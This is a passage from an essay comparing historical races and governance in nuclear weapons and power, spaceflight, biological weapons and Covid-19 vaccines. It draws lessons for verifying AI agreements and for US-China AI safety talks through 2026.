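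According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. That figure came too late to influence the test ban signed in 1963, because those children still had their baby teeth. But the survey group was already reporting steep increases, and a doctor who worked on the survey presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty.

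The survey measured exposure, not illness, and scientists disagreed about how much harm small doses did. But it gave the public evidence that didn't come from the agency testing the bombs.

### Whether rivalry or conflicting roles cost the AEC its credibility

The AEC's reactor decisions also damaged its credibility. In 1956, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts found too little information to show that the reactor could run there safely. But Strauss had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They also refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. One commissioner explained that waiting "might delay a very important program".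 Congress responded the next year by requiring public hearings and making the panel's reports on license applications public.

A more serious case came in 1970 and 1971. By then, utilities were ordering reactors four or five times as large as those running when the new ones were designed. If one lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, molten fuel might escape from the building meant to contain it. In small-scale experiments, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out of a broken pipe without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the failure didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. When the results came out, the AEC had to hold hearings, which lasted 135 days and revealed that its own experts disagreed.

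By that time, stricter rules no longer reassured people. In June 1971, the AEC proposed lowering the limits on radiation releases from plants by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits. Walker and Wellock quote a student who said of a government radiation expert, "we can't believe him. He works for the government."

By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted one agency to promote it and another to regulate it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in January 1975. Distrust was only one reason for the split. After the oil crisis of 1973, President Nixon wanted a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

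Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains much of how the United States handled fallout from nuclear tests. In April 1954, the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a pause in testing because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union might use a pause to catch up. Fear of helping the Soviet Union also gave officials a reason to keep test data secret. But the Atomic Energy Commission was judging the safety of its own bombs, so it might have played down the danger of fallout even without a rival.

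The AEC's conflicting roles explain the reactor cases better than rivalry does. When the AEC hid the cooling experiments, it was worried about impatient utilities, licensing delays and money for a new type of reactor. Walker and Wellock don't mention the Soviet Union among its motives.

The timing also suggests that rivalry alone wasn't enough to destroy trust. In the few polls from the 1950s, when the Cold War was intense, the public strongly favored nuclear power. Confidence had fallen badly by the summer of 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their weapons. The Vietnam War had also made Americans more suspicious of government in general. But the dispute over fallout from weapons tests had taught people to fear radiation, and the first widespread protests against planned reactors came after it. Rivalry therefore contributed to the later distrust,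 through both the tests and the rush that gave one agency incompatible jobs.

Congress separated those jobs despite the Cold War, but the change didn't restore public confidence. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, one poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed new nuclear plants than favored them.

### Races against rivals who weren't racing

The United States twice rushed to build nuclear weapons or missiles because it overestimated a rival. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) tells this history through the physicist Leo Szilard and the defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who both later regretted their parts in it.

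Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941. But Germany decided against a full-scale effort in June 1942. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the workers and materials elsewhere.

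The American bomb program continued after its purpose, to deter a German bomb, had disappeared. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

The "missile gap" was the fear, from 1957, that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by 1961 at the latest. Ellsberg, then at RAND, worked on how to deter a surprise Soviet attack with these missiles. A secret estimate in June 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, compared with about 40 for the United States.

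The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap to attack the Republicans in the 1960 election, though Belfield says it is still unclear whether he believed in it. As before, the buildup continued after the mistake was discovered.

Belfield estimates that these mistakes may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Nobody can know this, since another government might have built the bomb soon after the war. One reader of the essay argued that starting the bomb project was right given what people knew in 1939, and Belfield largely agrees. Another pointed out that two striking cases can't show that countries usually overestimate their rivals. The United States also underestimated a rival when it expected the first Soviet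 bomb to take much longer than it did.

The cases still show why a government should find out what its rival is doing before speeding up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, learning that rivals are close can make a race more dangerous, but in these cases accurate information would have revealed a large American lead. China's public AI models are close behind America's, so the equivalent mistake today would be to assume that Beijing has a crash program to build AGI, which its plans and spending don't suggest.

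### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first attempt to stop a nuclear arms race came in June 1946, when the United States had about nine bombs and no other country, including the Soviet Union, had any. The American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under his plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country, and no state could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

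The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons before working out inspections. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The American plan would have required Soviet leaders to open their country and stop their own bomb project while relying on a promise that the United States would disarm later. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have given up its advantage before it could check whether anyone was cheating.

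In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never put into effect because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

Historians disagree about who was to blame for the failure of international control. Belfield cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe for the view that the United States lacked interest in it, and John Lewis Gaddis for the view that Joseph Stalin was too distrustful to accept it. Both could be true, in which case a better-designed plan might also have failed, because verification can't help much when one side prefers having the bomb to any agreement.

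### How the test ban succeeded

The Partial Test Ban Treaty asked for much less. Public alarm, a frightening crisis and reliable detection all helped, but they played different parts.

Alarm put nuclear testing on the agenda. A month after Castle Bravo, Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a "standstill agreement" on tests, and protests spread. A treaty still took nine years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed.

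In October 1962, the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Kennedy later put the odds at between one in three and even. The crisis gave both leaders a stronger reason to seek an agreement, though it didn't settle their main dispute, over inspections.

Underground explosions were the difficulty, because they can look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The United States wanted the right to visit suspicious sites and by early 1963 was asking for seven inspections a year. The Soviet Union, which saw inspections as spying, offered at most three.

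Explosions above ground were much easier to detect. American aircraft had picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test in 1949, and both countries could also use seismometers, pressure sensors and underwater microphones. So the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country would monitor the other with its own equipment, so the deal, like Schelling's ordinary bargains, depended on something both sides could observe.

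Kennedy defended the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963 by speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", according to History News Network. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on August 5, and it took effect in October. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Much of the public pressure faded once the fallout had gone, and governments didn't agree on a ban covering underground tests until 1996. That ban has still not entered into force.

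This history partly supports the view that distrust can help governance. People who no longer accepted the AEC's assurances demanded a rule that didn't depend on those assurances. But the two governments adopted only the part of that rule that they could check and that required them to give up the least.

### What later agreements limited

The next agreements had similar gaps. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and two agreements signed in Moscow in May 1972 limited missiles and the defenses against them.

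| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | How countries checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | Underground tests and the number of weapons | Their own sensors, aircraft and satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed 1968, in force 1970 | Nuclear weapons outside the five states that had tested one before 1967 | The size of those five arsenals | International inspectors who account for nuclear material and use seals and cameras |
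| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses, to two sites per country with 100 interceptors each | Offensive weapons | Satellites and other national means |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles on land and submarines, for five years | Bombers and the number of warheads on each missile | Satellites and other national means |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded partly because both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. It required the five nuclear states only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, while North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Countries later gave inspectors wider powers.

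The 1972 agreements counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union.

However, satellites couldn't show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries took advantage of this. The United States put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles. That was 1,100 more warheads than the same missiles would have carried with one each, and it required no new launchers.

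The early agreements did little to reduce total stockpiles, as the figures below show. The American figures are official, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | About 28,000 | About 4,200 |
| 1972 | About 26,500 | About 14,500 |
| 1986 | About 23,000 | About 40,000 |

The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts to their nuclear arsenals only at the end of the Cold War, when they also accepted regular inspections of their missile bases. By then they had 15 years of practice at checking on each other by satellite.

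### Helping a rival keep its weapons safe

Rivals can also reduce danger without limiting their weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. It wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorized Soviet launch could kill Americans. In December 1962, a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it.

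The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that whether the United States shared such technology with rivals depended heavily on how complicated it was. A government can pass on the idea of a simple lock without revealing much else. More advanced systems require engineers from both countries to work together, which may expose weapon designs, so sharing them also requires trust that scientists have built up over years.

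American and Russian weapons scientists developed enough trust in the 1990s to work together on securing nuclear material. Relations with China went less well. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who took part in that work, recalls that China came late to civil nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. But the United States declined to share its locks with China in the 1990s, and contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended after accusations of Chinese spying.

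Some cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security center near Beijing. The nonprofit NTI (2026) says strategic competition has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met at the center this July. Shared danger evidently isn't enough to keep governments cooperating when their relations worsen.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks to argue that making Chinese AI safer may be in the United States' own interest. It warns against making China's AI more capable in the process, and suggests that talks about incident reporting or managing risks may be safer than technical help. This warning matters more for AI than it did for locks, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to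 an army, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency for superintelligence modeled on the one that inspects nuclear material. The researcher Mauricio Baker concluded the same year that verifying compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it had been for nuclear agreements, if governments prepared early. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House argued that nuclear governance was a poor model, because AI is much harder to define and track.

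The most obvious problem is counting. Anyone with a copy of a model can make another, so a limit on the number of models would do little. The chips that train them are easier to count, and Katzke and Futerman expect large data centers to be visible to other states. But a limit on chips would have the same weakness as the 1972 limit on launchers. Developers could use better methods to train a more powerful model on the same chips, just as engineers put more warheads on the same missiles.

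The American and Soviet governments owned all their warheads and could order their own forces to comply with an arms control agreement, but private companies build most frontier models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore work only if each government could also control its developers. Nuclear power is the better precedent for this, since governments have licensed and inspected privately owned reactors for decades. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic suggest that the US government can stop a company when it wants to.

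Dangerous AI work also leaves no debris cloud as a nuclear test does, so a company can train a model and use it internally without anyone outside noticing. In that respect, AI development resembles underground testing, where detection was uncertain and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A ban on releasing certain models would be much easier to check than a ban on training them, but it would miss any danger that arises before release.

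The lesson about conflicting roles applies most directly to AI. The Trump administration both promotes American AI and reviews the most powerful models through the NSA. The agency has an interest in using powerful models for intelligence work, though it doesn't promote AI as the AEC promoted reactors. Outside researchers can test a model once it is public, but they can't independently check an unreleased model or the NSA's results the way the scientists in St. Louis measured fallout.

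## Spaceflight, biological weapons and Covid-19 vaccines

In the nuclear case, rivalry, secrecy and the AEC's conflicting jobs did damage at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Other cases better isolate single steps of the claim. The race to the Moon shows whether rivals cut corners on safety, and the ban on biological weapons shows how reliable a promise is when nobody can check it. In 2020, while several countries raced to produce a Covid-19 vaccine, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether they would take one.

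### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad in Florida. The sealed cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which lets fire spread very fast. An electrical arc probably started a fire, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut. Toxic gases killed all three men. Managers hadn't classified the test as hazardous because the rocket carried no fuel, so no fire or medical team was standing by.

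Apollo had a deadline because of the Soviet Union. In 1961, weeks after the first Soviet cosmonaut reached orbit, President Kennedy called for a Moon landing before the end of the decade. But neither official inquiry blamed the deadline for the fire. NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board* concluded that the Apollo team had neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, in *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), blamed overconfidence after years of using pure oxygen successfully. At least one fatal design choice was a deliberate trade-off. Engineers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might have opened by accident in space.

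Even so, the board recorded signs of haste. The contractor, North American Aviation, delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. Test staff received a 209-page revision of their instructions at 5:30 the evening before the test, although the board found this didn't contribute to the accident. Six of the board's eight members came from NASA, so they had some reason not to question the agency's central goal, though the senators judged the board's work objective.

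The best evidence of schedule pressure comes from NASA's administrator, James Webb. That November, he told the senators that the redesigned spacecraft included safety improvements NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule". He didn't say that these would have saved the crew.

Eric Bergaust's book *Murder on Pad 34* accused NASA of putting speed above safety. *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history reproduced by Apollo Explorer, answers that schedules were "not the whole story" and quotes Grissom saying that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. This is a weak answer because an astronaut's willingness to accept danger doesn't show that the schedule didn't add to it.

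NASA's response to the fire is more encouraging. It postponed the first crewed Apollo flight from February 1967 to October 1968, strictly limited flammable material in the cabin and developed a quick-opening hatch. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for the flights. The estimated cost of the program rose by $472 million, or about 2%, but NASA still reached the Moon in July 1969. The delay did less harm than it might have because the lunar lander and the Saturn V rocket also needed the time.

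### What NASA hid from Congress

The fire also led senators to a harsh review of North American's management that NASA had kept from them. Apollo's program director, Samuel Phillips, had sent the contractor the review in late 1965. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, another copy of a NASA history, shows that his team complained about missed deadlines as well as technical faults. The contractor was therefore under pressure to work both faster and more carefully.

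When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips report a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Senators eventually got it from an unofficial source. Two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, wrote of "public and congressional trust forfeited by the agency's response" to their questions. They were criticizing the evasion more than the accident. The AEC similarly lost credibility by hiding its reactor experiments. Senators can't speak for the public, though, and they had their own reasons to resent an agency that misled them.

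Brooke and Percy also wrote that landing in the 1970s instead would not be a political disaster. The full committee agreed that safety should come before target dates but defended the deadline, mainly because a huge program without one would take ever more time and money. Rivalry had created the deadline, but managers would have wanted one anyway.

### Soyuz 1

After the fire, critics asked whether a "space race" really existed to justify such haste, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. The race was real, although the Soviet Union denied for years that it was trying to land people on the Moon. On April 23, 1967, it launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft. He died the next day when the capsule's parachutes failed.

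The spacecraft had never completed a fully successful test flight. The Space Review's *Fifty years later* describes three uncrewed attempts: one spacecraft failed to point the right way for reentry and was lost, one launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad, and one capsule came back with a hole in its heat shield. Officials then skipped a fourth test and planned to dock two crewed spacecraft. Nine days before the launch, technical managers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two vehicles, according to The Space Review.

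Soviet leaders were anxious for a spectacular flight because the United States was ahead. It had flown ten Gemini missions in the two years since a cosmonaut last flew. Soviet leaders also wanted a success to celebrate around May Day and in the 50th anniversary year of the revolution, which helps explain the date. Smithsonian Magazine adds that the flight would coincide with a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders.

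A government commission found that, high in the atmosphere, air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the parachute's container and jammed the parachute. The Space Review also blames political pressure and a system that discouraged dissent. At least three officials had objected to the launch, but the majority overruled them. Vasilii Mishin, who led the design bureau and had his own reputation to protect, later complained of constant pressure from above but denied that it had caused errors.

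Soyuz 1 is a clearer case of corner-cutting than Apollo 1, because another uncrewed test flight with an undamaged capsule would have had a good chance of revealing the parachute fault. No uncrewed Soyuz had come down from space intact. The one capsule that returned had a hole in it, so the pressure difference involved in the parachute failure never built up. More caution might not have saved Komarov, however, since even the officials who objected never suspected the parachute, and at least four drop tests had missed the fault.

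Komarov's superiors knew the risks of haste. That March, Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, said in a radio interview that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. During Komarov's flight, the state news agency reported that all was going to plan. Soviet citizens couldn't read an independent account, and no free polls show whether they trusted the official one.

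The two accidents, which killed four people, also stopped the race for a time, without any agreement between the two countries. Neither launched another crew until October 1968, so each lost less ground by waiting than it would have if the other had kept flying.

### Agreements in space

On the day of the Apollo fire, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty. It bans countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit and from claiming the Moon as territory. It does not restrict what the American and Soviet militaries valued most, including spy satellites and missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets.

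Neither superpower could inspect the other's satellites for bombs, so the chance of detection in the earlier formula for credible promises was modest. The treaty worked anyway because the gain from cheating was also modest, since a bomb in orbit is harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground. The Soviet Union did test a system that could send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth, but American officials decided that this didn't break the treaty.

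Cooperation on crewed flight took longer. In July 1975, an Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit, and the crews visited each other. Engineers from both countries had spent three years designing compatible docking equipment. Because Apollo flew with low-pressure oxygen and Soyuz with ordinary air, the Americans built an airlock to connect them. Soviet engineers also had to explain to NASA how three cosmonauts had died in 1971. The mission shows that rivals can share safety information when their own crews depend on it. But by then the United States had won the race to the Moon, so neither side had much to lose by helping the other. Relations later worsened, and the two countries didn't fly together again until the 1990s.

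### A ban nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had given up its own program in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

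The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its program. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible. Stronger evidence came when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 20 years after the signing, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed.

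All three terms of the formula favored breaking this promise. Soviet leaders evidently thought the weapons were worth having, outsiders were unlikely to get proof, and the veto protected the country from formal punishment. Distrust may also have contributed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors thought the same, inspections might have helped by showing them that the American program had ended.

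A government's signature is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when cheating is easy to hide. The convention still has value, because it forced the Soviet Union to hide its program and most of its nearly 190 members show no sign of breaking it. But talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft that it said would miss cheats and expose commercial and defense secrets.

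AI has a similar problem, because a data center can use the same chips to train a harmless model or a dangerous one, just as a laboratory can use much the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. The Sverdlovsk case also suggests that insiders are valuable, because satellites could photograph the buildings, but a scientist who worked in the program knew what they were for.

### The vaccine race of 2020

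On August 11, 2020, Russia became the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine for general use. It had tested the vaccine on only 76 people and had not yet begun the large trial that normally comes before approval. The vaccine was named Sputnik V, after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and its backers presented it as another Russian first.

A large trial later put the vaccine's effectiveness at about 92%, but nobody could have known that when Russia approved it in August. Being first didn't win over the Russian public, most of whom still said that winter that they didn't want the vaccine. Many of them already distrusted vaccines and official claims, so the early approval was only one possible reason.

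Four weeks after Russia's announcement, the heads of nine Western drug companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, jointly promised to seek approval or emergency authorization only after a large trial, designed to satisfy expert regulators, had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Unlike AI companies' commitments, the promise had no exception for what competitors might do. It counts against the idea that one careless rival forces everyone else to lower their standards.

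The companies could make this promise without losing customers to Sputnik V, because American pharmacies can't sell a vaccine without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By contrast, an American programmer can download a Chinese model in minutes. The FDA would also see the trial data, so a company that broke the pledge had little chance of hiding it.

The United States had its own reasons to move quickly. By mid-September, Covid-19 had killed nearly 200,000 Americans, and President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that willingness to be vaccinated fell over the summer, and Pew's *Intent to Get a COVID-19 Vaccine Rises to 60%* (2020) shows that it later partly recovered.

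| When Pew asked | Would definitely or probably get vaccinated |
| --- | --- |
| Late April and early May 2020 | 72% |
| September 8–13, 2020 | 51% |
| November 18–29, 2020 | 60% |

Each survey had more than 10,000 respondents, so the changes are far too large to be due to chance. The nine companies published their pledge on the first day of the September survey, too late to prevent the summer's fall, and many respondents may not have heard of it. The rise to 60% came after the pledge, but also after the election and after Pfizer and Moderna announced that their vaccines were more than 90% effective. The trial results seem the most likely cause. Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* (2020) links the rise to growing confidence that the development process would produce a safe and effective vaccine.

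Vaccine uptake was more encouraging than people's earlier statements. By August 2021, about 70% of American adults had received at least one dose. O'Neill's preference for behavior over polls is useful here, because a person who would refuse a hypothetical vaccine may accept a real one with published results.

### Speed, politics or nationality

In a September 2020 Pew survey, 78% of Americans were more worried that approval of a Covid-19 vaccine would move too fast than too slowly, including 69% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that the public notices haste and dislikes it. But Pew didn't ask why people thought the process was rushed, so it is unclear whether they blamed the election, the pandemic or competition with other countries.

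Election politics alone is a poor explanation for the fall in willingness to be vaccinated. KOAA, a Colorado television station, reported that willingness fell from 65% to 44% among Republicans and from 79% to 58% among Democrats, a drop of 21 points in each group. If Democrats' distrust of Trump had been the main cause, willingness should have fallen further among Democrats than among Republicans. The two groups could still have had different reasons, since some Republicans, for instance, may have come to see the virus as less dangerous.

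An experiment separates the possible causes better. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020) showed 1,971 American adults pairs of imaginary vaccines, using a conjoint design like Lundgren and Tallberg's. People could choose either vaccine or neither, then said how likely they were to take each one. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

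| Change in the vaccine | Effect on choosing it | Effect on willingness to take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% effective instead of 50% | +16 | +9 |
| Severe side effects in 1 in 1,000,000 people instead of 1 in 10,000 | +7 | +4 |
| Emergency authorization instead of full approval | −3 | −2 |
| From Britain instead of the United States | −4 | −2 |
| From China instead of the United States | −13 | −10 |
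| Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead of Trump | +9 | +7 |
| Recommended by Biden instead of Trump | +2* | +2* |

A faster approval route had far too small an effect to explain a fall of 21 points. But the experiment probably understates the damage that haste does, because respondents saw exact figures for effectiveness and side effects. The main worry about a rushed vaccine is that nobody knows those figures yet.

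Recommendations mattered more. The CDC's worked better than Trump's, but Biden's was not clearly better, which suggests that people wanted an expert rather than a different politician. The FDA had trouble filling that role that summer. In August, its commissioner appeared beside Trump, greatly overstated the benefits of a plasma treatment, and soon had to apologize. A regulator can show its independence by making a powerful politician wait, as the FDA did in October when it asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, which made approval before the election practically impossible.

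Apart from effectiveness, nationality had the largest effect. People were as reluctant to take a Chinese vaccine as one that was much less effective. When choosing between pairs, they picked a British vaccine about 4 points less often than an American one, which suggests a general preference for American products. They picked a Chinese vaccine another 9 points less often. National rivalry may explain some of those 9 points, but so may doubts about the quality of Chinese products or anger that the pandemic began in China. The survey took place on July 9, before Russia registered Sputnik V, so the registration did not affect the results.

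Later studies found similar preferences. In *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines*, Daziano (2022) found that Americans viewed Chinese origin very negatively. They also preferred American and British vaccines to a German one, even though Germany is an ally and the German company BioNTech developed the vaccine that Pfizer sold. For *Which vaccine attributes foster vaccine uptake?*, Stöckli, Spälti and colleagues (2022) put similar choices to 5,432 people in France, Germany and Sweden in spring 2021. These respondents were also less favorable to Chinese and Russian vaccines, but cared more about effectiveness and side effects. None of these features made much difference to people who were already hesitant about vaccines.

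National rivalry therefore seems to have reduced trust mainly in the other side's vaccine, while people worried about haste in their own country whatever its cause. Similarly, Americans could distrust a Chinese AI model because of where it comes from and an American one because its developer seems rushed. However, DeepSeek's popularity in American app stores suggests that a model's Chinese origin may not put Americans off.

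### Comparing the cases

| Case | Was safety cut? | Did public trust fall? | Was there an agreement? | Could others check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons and power | Yes, in weapons tests and some reactor decisions | Yes, with concealment a major cause | Yes, from 1963, with large gaps | Mostly, because it limited things that sensors and satellites could detect |
| Spaceflight, United States | Partly; NASA put off some known improvements | Senators said so, but no poll isolates the effect | Outer Space Treaty, 1967; joint mission, 1975 | Hardly for weapons in orbit; yes for the joint mission |
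| Spaceflight, Soviet Union | Yes; a crew flew before any test had fully succeeded | Unknown | The same two | The same |
| Biological weapons | Unclear, though anthrax escaped in 1979 | Unknown, since the program was secret | Yes, 1972 | No, and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Covid-19 vaccines | In Russia, yes; American regulators held to large trials | Willingness fell by 21 points, then recovered 9 | Not between countries; nine companies made a joint pledge | Yes, through regulators and published trials |

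Safety suffered in most of these races, but they are much weaker evidence that rivalry affects public trust. Only the vaccine race has repeated polls on public trust, and a deadly disease and an election also added pressure for speed in that case. Agreements lasted best when cheating was easy to detect or hardly worth the effort.

These cases are a biased sample. Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 are famous because people died. The Soviet Union also took great risks to stay ahead with its Voskhod flights of 1964 and 1965, but the crews survived, so few people study them as safety failures. A fair estimate of how often rivalry leads to disaster would have to count such successes, as well as accidents that happened without a close race. One such accident was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, long after NASA had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon. The commission that investigated it found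 that an overambitious launch schedule had put pressure on NASA.

Technologies that countries chose not to build are even easier to overlook. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget projects abandoned at the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Countries started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs, and most ended without a bomb, so a history that covers only the countries that built one makes restraint look rarer than it was.

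Including more cases creates a different problem, because it is often unclear why a project stopped. Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of restraint, many of which still need closer study. Some of these projects may have stopped for other reasons. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for gasoline cars, which were seen as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries may have mattered more. Maas finds only a few cases in which treaty obligations, public pressure or worry about risk seems to have been decisive.

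Maas also doubts that AI will be easy to restrain. Countries found it easier to give up technologies that took years to pay off, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. AI companies earn money from each new model, and many of them compete. But Maas was writing in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and public dislike is less clearly absent now that most Americans say AI is developing too fast.

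## Talks between the United States and China on AI safety

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI safety on and off since 2024. By early December 2026, they had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They had not published a treaty or any terms that would let either country check on the other.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | What came out of it | Form |
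| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | The first formal talks between the two governments on AI | No joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Separate statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety | Nothing signed |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements in similar words |
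| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, and "minimum guardrails" | Mainly remarks by Trump and his Treasury secretary |

The Lima statement's promise not to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war is the easiest to believe. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems, but a leader would gain almost nothing by breaking the promise.

After Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the American side. On September 20, he met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where the two sides proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Four days later, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is". The governments announced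 the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of that week.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' official texts, which use different names for the talks. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange that November.

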